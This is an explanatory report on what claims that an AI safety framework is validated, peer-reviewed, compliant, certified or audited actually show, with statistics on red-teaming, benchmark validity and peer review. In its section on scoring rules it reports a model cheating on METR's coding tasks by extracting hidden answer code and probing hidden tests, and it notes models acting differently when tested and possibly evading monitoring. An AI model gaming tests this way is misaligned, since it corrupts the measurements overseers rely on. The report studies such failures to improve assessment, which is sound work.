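# Validation, peer review, compliance, certification and audit as evidence for AI safety frameworks

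## What an AI safety framework is and what can be claimed for it

An AI safety framework is a document or method that sets out how to find the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), measure them and keep them acceptable. Companies write them for their own models, standards bodies write them for organisations in general, and researchers propose them in papers. People who promote a framework often describe it as "validated", "peer-reviewed", "compliant", "certified" or "audited". Each of these labels means something narrower than "shown to be safe", though it is easily misread that way. A referee who recommends a manuscript to a journal and an inspector who signs a certificate examine different things to answer different questions, and neither has necessarily watched an AI system at work.

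### Three kinds of framework

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its policy a Preparedness Framework. Many of these policies stem from a promise that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI, had not.

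Meta's framework, for example, names outcomes that the company regards as catastrophic, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and lists the abilities a model would need to bring them about. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a large corporate network whose owner has followed good security practice.

Stelling and colleagues compare frameworks to an ideal one that works as a set of if-then rules. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger (say, the share of network-attack tasks that a model completes) and a measurable sign of protection (say, the share of attack requests that the safeguards block), and sets a threshold for each. If the danger measure reaches its threshold, the protection measure must already have reached its own. If it cannot, the company stops development or deployment. Real frameworks fall well short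 of this ideal. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they will tolerate, and most of the documents hedge important steps with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

Management standards and risk guides address organisations of every sort. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes as the first standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its development or use of AI. It covers management across the organisation rather than the details of particular AI applications, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the firm that built the tool could both adopt it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide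 for any sector or use. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST is revising the guide.

Researchers develop technical safety schemes for particular systems. Several papers have proposed one such scheme, the safety case, for frontier AI, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list the arguments on which such a case typically rests: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Each argument depends on its premises remaining true. For example, an inability argument may fail once the company gives the model a new tool.

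### Why the labels matter now

A company's safety framework used to be little more than a voluntary publication, but laws now refer to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind California's approach, which has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Those checks require capable evaluators, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California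 will have to strengthen its supply of them.

Governments have also begun to recommend outside assessment. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include using independent external auditors. (The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directs them to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) Developers have made their own promises, including in the White House accord of September 2026.

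In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any ordinary user. Auditing as they define it, which requires deep and secure access to a company's non-public information, did not yet exist, although they counted a few early pilots at the lowest of their proposed levels of assurance. Demand for terms such as "audited" and "certified" has therefore grown faster than the capacity to justify them, which is a good reason to read such terms closely.

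### Five questions to ask of any claim

Brundage and colleagues note that nobody can interpret an assessment properly without knowing who performed it, when, why and how. For claims about safety frameworks, five questions cover the ground:

1. What did the assessor examine?
2. Against which criterion, that is, which requirement or question?
3. On what evidence?
4. Who was the assessor, and what ties did the assessor have to the company?
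5. As of what date does the finding hold?

Stelling and colleagues' published scores are a convenient test case. Overall results range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, comes third with 24%. A press officer could fairly write that independent researchers had ranked G42's safety framework third among twelve.

The researchers assessed only the text of each framework, not model cards (the documents in which developers report on particular models), research papers or anything that happens inside the company. They used 65 weighted criteria from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025. The researchers call these criteria aspirational, so a score of 24% is neither a pass nor a fail. The choice of criteria matters a good deal. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but AI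 Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers broader safety practice, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The evidence consists of quotations from the frameworks, with a written reason for every score. The researchers who did the scoring worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's framework. They disclose this, and a reader of the press officer's sentence would want to know it. The date matters most for Anthropic, whose 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The scores hold up under all five questions, but only as scores for particular texts, on particular dates, against one demanding standard.

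That study reports more about how it was done than most do. *Audit Cards* (2025) applied a template of contextual details to 20 reports of AI evaluations, giving each detail 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The reports scored highest on what the evaluators covered (1.25 on average) and how they did it (1.15), both still close to minimal. Only 7 of the 20 stated what resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model, computing power and time. Four stated whether the report had been peer reviewed or otherwise checked for quality before publication. Few indicated when their findings would go out of date, although, in the judgement of Brundage and colleagues, AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

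### Objects of assessment

The most troublesome question is what the assessor examined, because "safety framework" can refer to several linked things. It helps to distinguish five of them.

| Object | What an assessor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether the document contains a given commitment | Whether the company keeps it, and whether it is a good one |
| Procedures | Whether staff carry out the steps the document describes | Whether those steps reduce the risk |
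| Model | What the model can do, and tends to do, under test | How it behaves inside a product, with tools, filters and real users |
| Deployed system | How one product behaves in the configuration under examination | Other products, later configurations, actual harm |
| Outcomes | Which incidents came to light over a period | Whether the framework, luck or poor detection explains the record |

A finding about a framework's text does not carry over to the developer's conduct or to later versions of the text. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. An assessor who credited the framework for that commitment would have read the text correctly but been wrong about xAI's conduct. Stelling and colleagues record that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results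 on cyber evaluations exceeded them, and that the final version of August 2025 no longer included them.

A company may also manage risk better than its published policy suggests. Similar gaps exist between a model and the products built on it, and between one product and a company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. Two products can run on the same model with different instructions, filters and tools, and switching on one tool or relaxing one filter can change the risk materially. A model with worrying abilities may therefore do little harm behind strong controls. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still assist harm once a developer builds it into an agent that takes many steps on its own. Companies also have more than one system, so an audit can establish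 that the flagship product is under good control and miss an internal research model with wider permissions.

Even if procedures are good, their effect on risk remains uncertain. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and ISO adds in a note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A finding about one object can be some evidence about another. For example, a company that has written down a clear commitment is presumably somewhat more likely to act on it than one that has written nothing. But inferring conduct from text, or a product's properties from a model's, requires an extra premise that somebody has to check. Stelling and colleagues state theirs when they write that closing the gap between typical frameworks and the best existing provisions could bring a substantial gain in safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction".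 Reading frameworks cannot establish whether that assumption is true.

### A claim with six labels

The following sentence is invented. It describes no real company, and it will serve as the test case from here on:

> Our safety framework is validated, peer-reviewed, compliant with the EU AI Act, conformity-assessed, ISO/IEC 42001 certified and independently audited.

In their ordinary technical senses, the labels amount to this:

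- "Validated": tests or observed outcomes have shown that the framework does its job under the conditions of its use.
- "Peer-reviewed": other researchers judged a manuscript before a journal or conference accepted it.
- "Compliant with the EU AI Act": the company's conduct meets the binding rules of that law.
- "Conformity-assessed": somebody, possibly the company itself, has demonstrated that the object of the assessment fulfils specified requirements.
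- "ISO/IEC 42001 certified": a third party has formally stated that the company's AI management system meets the standard.
- "Independently audited": a qualified outsider has examined evidence systematically and stated a conclusion against criteria.

The sentence applies all six labels to "our safety framework", although a manuscript, a company's conduct and a management system are different things. It gives little information on the other four questions. It names two identifiable criteria, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, but does not specify what the framework was "validated" or "audited" against. It includes the word "independently" but does not name the auditor, and it gives no evidence or date.

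## Empirical validation: what tests of models and safeguards show

Of the six labels in the invented claim, "validated" is the closest in meaning to "shown to work", but people also use it loosely to mean evaluated or verified. Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true or a requirement is met. Validation goes further than either and checks whether something does its job in actual use.

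Suppose a framework requires a company's filter to block at least 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A team evaluates the filter by sending it 2,000 such requests and counting the refusals. If the filter refuses 1,920 of them, or 96%, the team has verified that it met the requirement on those requests. Validating the filter means determining whether it stops real attackers. The test results are evidence of that only if the 2,000 requests resemble what attackers send, and even then somebody has to show that letting 5% through is tolerable.

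### Four steps from a test score to acceptable risk

A company that calls its framework validated may have any of four findings in mind, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. A model scored X on a test.
2. A safeguard held under attack.
3. The company's decision rule fired when it should have.
4. The framework kept risk acceptable.

To score a model, testers need a fixed version of it, a set of tasks, a scoring rule and enough runs to estimate the margin of error. To show that a safeguard held, they also need attackers who are trying to defeat it, and a record of those attackers' skill, time and methods.

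Checking a decision rule, the if-then part of a framework, requires different evidence. There must be cases in which a model had the dangerous capability, and evidence that the company's tests detected it and that the company then acted. If a rule has never been triggered, every model so far may have been harmless, or the tests may have missed a dangerous one. A company can also change the rule, as xAI did between its draft and final frameworks.

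Showing that a framework kept risk acceptable requires evidence of real-world outcomes and a way to estimate what would have happened without the framework.

Most published evidence is limited to scores and attack results, largely for practical reasons. An outside tester can produce either in days with access only to the model. Judging a decision rule requires records of what the company knew and decided, and judging outcomes requires years. Time is short even for the quick tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

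### What a clean record can establish

If testers attack a safeguard 1,000 times and it holds every time, the result can put an upper limit on its failure rate but cannot show that the rate is zero. A safeguard that fails once in 500 attempts would still have about one chance in seven of withstanding all 1,000 attacks.

Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

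(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples above 30 and warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is free of the suspected effect. How much such a result shows also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long.

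If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many times a language model will fail by multiplying its failure rate by the number of uses. At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses of the kind tested would produce 3,000 failures.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
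|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were 0.3%, only about one in twenty runs of 1,000 trials would have no failures. How much 3,000 failures matter depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate 3,000 rude replies, but probably not 3,000 sets of usable instructions for a weapon.

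Two of the table's rows come from real tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used suites for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. The largest has 2,100 questions, and another, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. An unsafe model that fails on one prompt in 100 has a less than 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without failing, so AdvBench is more than large enough to catch failures that common. But a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 about 95% of the time. Passing is then almost no evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe models would both usually pass.

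Nobody has good figures for how often models fail in the most catastrophic categories, and Kaur does not claim any. But if such failures are very rare, passive tests of any realistic size cannot rule them out. She assumes at most 100,000 independent trials, which can at best show that the failure rate is below about 30 in a million.

Companies could at least publish the numbers readers need for this arithmetic. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

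### Attackers and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is the same in use as in testing, and neither assumption is safe for AI.

Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse its siblings. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of variants and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts are then worth roughly 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. (Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for published results.)

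It can also be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

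Adaptive attackers are a bigger problem. A skilled attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur counts a hundred such probes by one expert as a single trial, because each probe depends on the ones before it. Once an attack works, its inventor can repeat it and share it, so a failure rate that was close to zero in testing can be close to one for anyone who knows the attack. The failures may come from prompts that the test hardly covered but that later users send often. In that case, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless someone can show that the test prompts are similar to the ones users send.

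Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because they imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. Settling whether the benchmarks are realistic would require comparing them with a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

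Adaptive attack also makes good red-teaming valuable. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that single campaign. If the same campaign would break safe models 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. The strength of the claim "our red team could not break it" therefore depends on how often that red team breaks models known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models on which they could measure this, but almost none publish the result.

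Even without an attacker, adding a tool, relaxing a filter or updating the model creates a system that the testers did not test. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a Transluce study from August 2026 in which frontier models changed their behaviour, slightly on average, depending on who they believed was asking.

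Better statistics can address some of these difficulties. Developers usually fix the failures they find, so it is more useful to estimate the probability that the next use will produce a failure of a kind nobody has seen. Testers also tend to check results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary 95% bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that gives an upper bound on this probability after each test. The bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop. On records of real coding agents, the procedure gave tighter bounds than older methods.

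The guarantee holds only if the pattern of use stays fixed, the developer can sample that use or relate it to the test by a known correction, and someone labels failures reliably. It does not cover an opponent who changes tactics after release. New kinds of failure are also counted equally, however severe they are, so a developer who wants a guarantee about catastrophes would have to define failure from the start to include only catastrophes.

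### Construct validity

Even a test with many independent trials may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. It matters most for properties nobody can observe directly, such as "reasoning" or "safety".

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, filtered from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what property it was meant to measure, what task stood in for that property, how the makers scored the task and what they concluded. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

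The papers often had basic weaknesses. About 78% defined the property they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. This problem was especially common in alignment benchmarks, which often try to measure something like "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

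A subtler fault is reusing material made for another purpose. For instance, mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

These percentages depend on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review covered papers only up to 2024 and left out companies' private tests, which may be better or worse. Still, a reader who sees that a model "scored 92% on safety" has good reason to ask how the makers defined safety.

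SWE-bench Verified shows how a careful benchmark can go wrong. It has 500 real software problems, which a model solves by writing code changes that pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the set "human-validated" and connected the ability to do such work with a risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The phrase was accurate: three software experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI had removed the faulty ones. But this review validated only the problems, not the connection between solving them and a risk level.

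In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features missing from the description.

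That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If the rest of the set was sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining gap had little to do with ability. (The 59.4% applies only to problems that the model often failed, and it would be wrong to extend it to the whole set.)

The audit also found that exposure to the tasks in training could inflate scores. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on coding ability, faulty marking and memory, and readers cannot tell from the score how much each contributed.

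For a safety framework, errors that lower a score are more worrying than errors that raise it. If the framework requires protections once a model reaches a certain level of capability, a test that understates capability may leave the company without the protections it promised. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now also marks it as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken and acknowledges that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases.

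### How a scoring rule changes the result

Even with sound tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as success. This choice was unusually stark in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

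GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR (2026) published three results from the same set of runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
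| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Each rule is flawed. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

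If a framework required stronger protections once a model's horizon passed 40 hours, the company would have to act under two of these scoring rules but not under METR's usual one. A threshold is therefore incomplete without a scoring rule, and a company that picks the rule after seeing the results is in effect deciding whether the stronger protections apply.

OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level at which a model could drive AI research by itself. METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of it. The time horizon could not support that judgement, so METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Outside opinions on whether a model has reached a developer's threshold are rare and useful. But this one rests partly on the company's own evidence, and a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI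 the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and also that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

### A trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks test a model without the people who use it, but some dangers depend heavily on what those people can do. AI companies worry that their models could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written biology tests, but a beginner also has to keep cells alive and handle a pipette. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much models help beginners in a real laboratory.

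For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

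The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 4 of 77 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6, so it would be a mistake to report that "AI does not help novices make viruses". The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

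Other results lean towards some help. The AI group did better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and its members tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis that the researchers devised afterwards, pooling all the tasks, AI access multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match that of the main result, but the two intervals describe different quantities.)

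A trial could support a claim of safety if the researchers stated beforehand the largest tolerable increase in success, and then showed that the whole interval for the measured increase lay below it. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, and the field has not agreed on how large an increase is tolerable. If the limit were a 50% increase, their main result would not rule out a larger one.

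The trial also included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and by the following June METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and the researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial did not test any safeguards. It did directly measure people doing physical work, which no benchmark score can replace. Experts surveyed by the researchers had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both forecasts were far from the actual results.

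### What validating a whole framework would take

Validating a framework as a whole requires a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, or an equally clear criterion, that an observer can check the outcome against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power.

The decision rule would need its own tests. A company could put a model it knows to be dangerous through its ordinary process, without telling the staff involved, and see whether the evaluators flag it and the managers stop the release. It could repeat this with different dangers, and with harmless models to count false alarms. This extends Kaur's test of a red team to the whole organisation. It would be expensive and awkward but is feasible now.

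Testing whether frameworks prevent catastrophes is much harder, because catastrophes are rare and there are few companies to study. Suppose that twelve companies each followed a framework for three years and no catastrophe occurred. Even if those 36 company-years were independent, which they are not, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 8% on each company's annual risk of catastrophe. That level of risk would be unacceptable. There would also be no comparison group to show whether the frameworks had made any difference.

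Smaller incidents and near misses are more common than disasters and would give researchers more to count, if they knew how the two were related. A low count would also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was fairly overt. If later models misbehaved less, METR would have to consider whether they had learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that tests before release cannot settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

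No published study appears to have measured whether a frontier safety framework reduced risk. Stelling and colleagues assessed whole frameworks, but only as written documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. It adds that outside assessment is still limited even on whether companies follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

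If the company in the invented claim did have 1,000 clean and independent trials of its safeguards, it could replace the word "validated" with this:

> In March 2026, outside testers made 1,000 independent attempts, of kinds we list, to get past the safeguards on version 2 of our model. None succeeded, which puts the failure rate for such attempts below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. We have not tested whether our decision rules take effect when they should, or whether our framework keeps risk acceptable.

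## Peer review: what referees check

A company may have published a paper about its framework even if it has little evidence that the framework works. If a journal or conference accepted the paper, the company can truthfully call the paper peer-reviewed. Referees, the researchers who judge such papers, rely almost entirely on what the authors wrote.

### How a paper gets accepted

At a journal, an editor reads each submission and rejects many immediately. The rest go to two or three specialists, who usually stay anonymous. Each specialist writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The authors revise and reply, sometimes over several rounds, and then the editor decides.

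Most machine-learning research goes to conferences, which run on a fixed timetable. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors submit about nine pages and can add an appendix and code. Each paper goes to several referees, who do not know who wrote it. Each referee has a few weeks to read a few submissions and scores them on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The authors answer the criticisms, the referees discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision.

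Good referees catch things that a lay reader would miss, such as a method that does not suit the question, a missing comparison, or a "new" idea that somebody has already published. They rarely rerun the experiments or inspect the raw data, because they are unpaid and short of time, and many AI experiments need more computing power than a referee has. NeurIPS does not require them to read the appendix. If a paper describes the safety filter in a commercial product, the referees will almost certainly judge the description without testing the product.

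### Planted errors

Researchers have tested referees by giving them papers with known faults. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a medical paper that was ready for publication. They sent it to 420 of the *British Medical Journal*'s referees, and 221 returned a report. On average, a referee commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number.

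Ten years later, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 of the same journal's referees to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Each referee received three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training helped only slightly. They were best at spotting a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the referees who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

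Editors usually have more than one report. If three referees each had a 29% chance of catching a given error, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same conspicuous faults. The studies may also underestimate referees, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. They used medical papers, so the exact rates may not apply to AI. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that referees would have found every serious mistake.

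### One set of papers, two committees

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent 882 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 580, and they disagreed on the other 203, or 23%.

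That sounds tolerable, but most submissions fail anyway. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers, so two committees that drew lots would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%. The real committees did better than that, though not by a wide margin. The same counts show that rejection was a far more stable verdict than acceptance:

- If one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time.
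- If one committee rejected a paper, the other rejected it 85% of the time.

Two committees can disagree without either making a mistake, because many papers are borderline and reasonable people can differ on how much originality matters compared with thoroughness. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited a 2014 experiment of the same kind. They attributed half of the variation in referees' quality scores to subjective opinion. Among accepted papers, the scores did not predict how often the work was later cited. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

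Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another conference. A paper with a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 68% chance of being accepted within four attempts, if the attempts are independent. Readers can't tell from the label "peer-reviewed" how many conferences rejected the paper first.

### Reviews written with AI

Referees now often use language models, sometimes to write the whole review. *Nature* reported one estimate in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026, another leading conference. It classed 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. These figures are rough, because detection software makes mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject.

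ICML, a third large conference, hid instructions in the manuscripts it sent to referees, so that a language model given the file would insert telltale phrases into its review. In March 2026 it announced that it had rejected 497 submissions because referees connected with them had used AI after agreeing not to.

AI can also improve reviews. At ICLR 2025, organisers gave randomly selected referees automated comments on their drafts, pointing out problems such as vague criticisms. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* that 27% of the referees who received comments revised their reviews. But if a referee pastes a manuscript into an AI model and submits the output as the review, a reader who takes "peer-reviewed" to mean that several experts read the paper may be wrong.

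### From acceptance to replication

As well as reviewing a paper, some conferences and journals check its artefacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind it. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), sets out separate badges for working artefacts, reproduced results and replicated results. The meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" vary between fields, and the ACM previously used them the other way round.

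Suppose that a paper describes a filter that blocks 96% of requests for help with a cyberattack. The checks would go like this:

| Check | What somebody does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Referees read the paper and find the claim credible | The code may not run, or may not give 96% |
| Artefact check | An evaluator runs the code and confirms that it works as documented | The result may depend on choices the authors made |
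| Reproduction | Another team runs the authors' code on the authors' requests and gets about 96% | The requests may be unlike those that attackers send |
| Independent replication | Another team builds the filter from the description, writes its own requests and gets a similar result | The company may use a different filter in its product |

Independent replication is slow and often fails. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to implement 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, of which 162 (63.5%) succeeded. Some of the failures may reflect the limits of whoever made the attempt, and the papers were not a random sample. Still, more than a third could not be reproduced from their text, although most of the papers had presumably satisfied referees.

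### When the paper proposes a framework

If a peer-reviewed journal or conference accepts a company's paper proposing a safety framework, that is modest evidence that the proposal is coherent, takes account of earlier work and adds to it. Referees may also have improved the proposal, perhaps by asking how the company would score a test that triggers a threshold. They will not know whether the company has adopted the framework, whether staff follow it or whether it has ever stopped a dangerous release.

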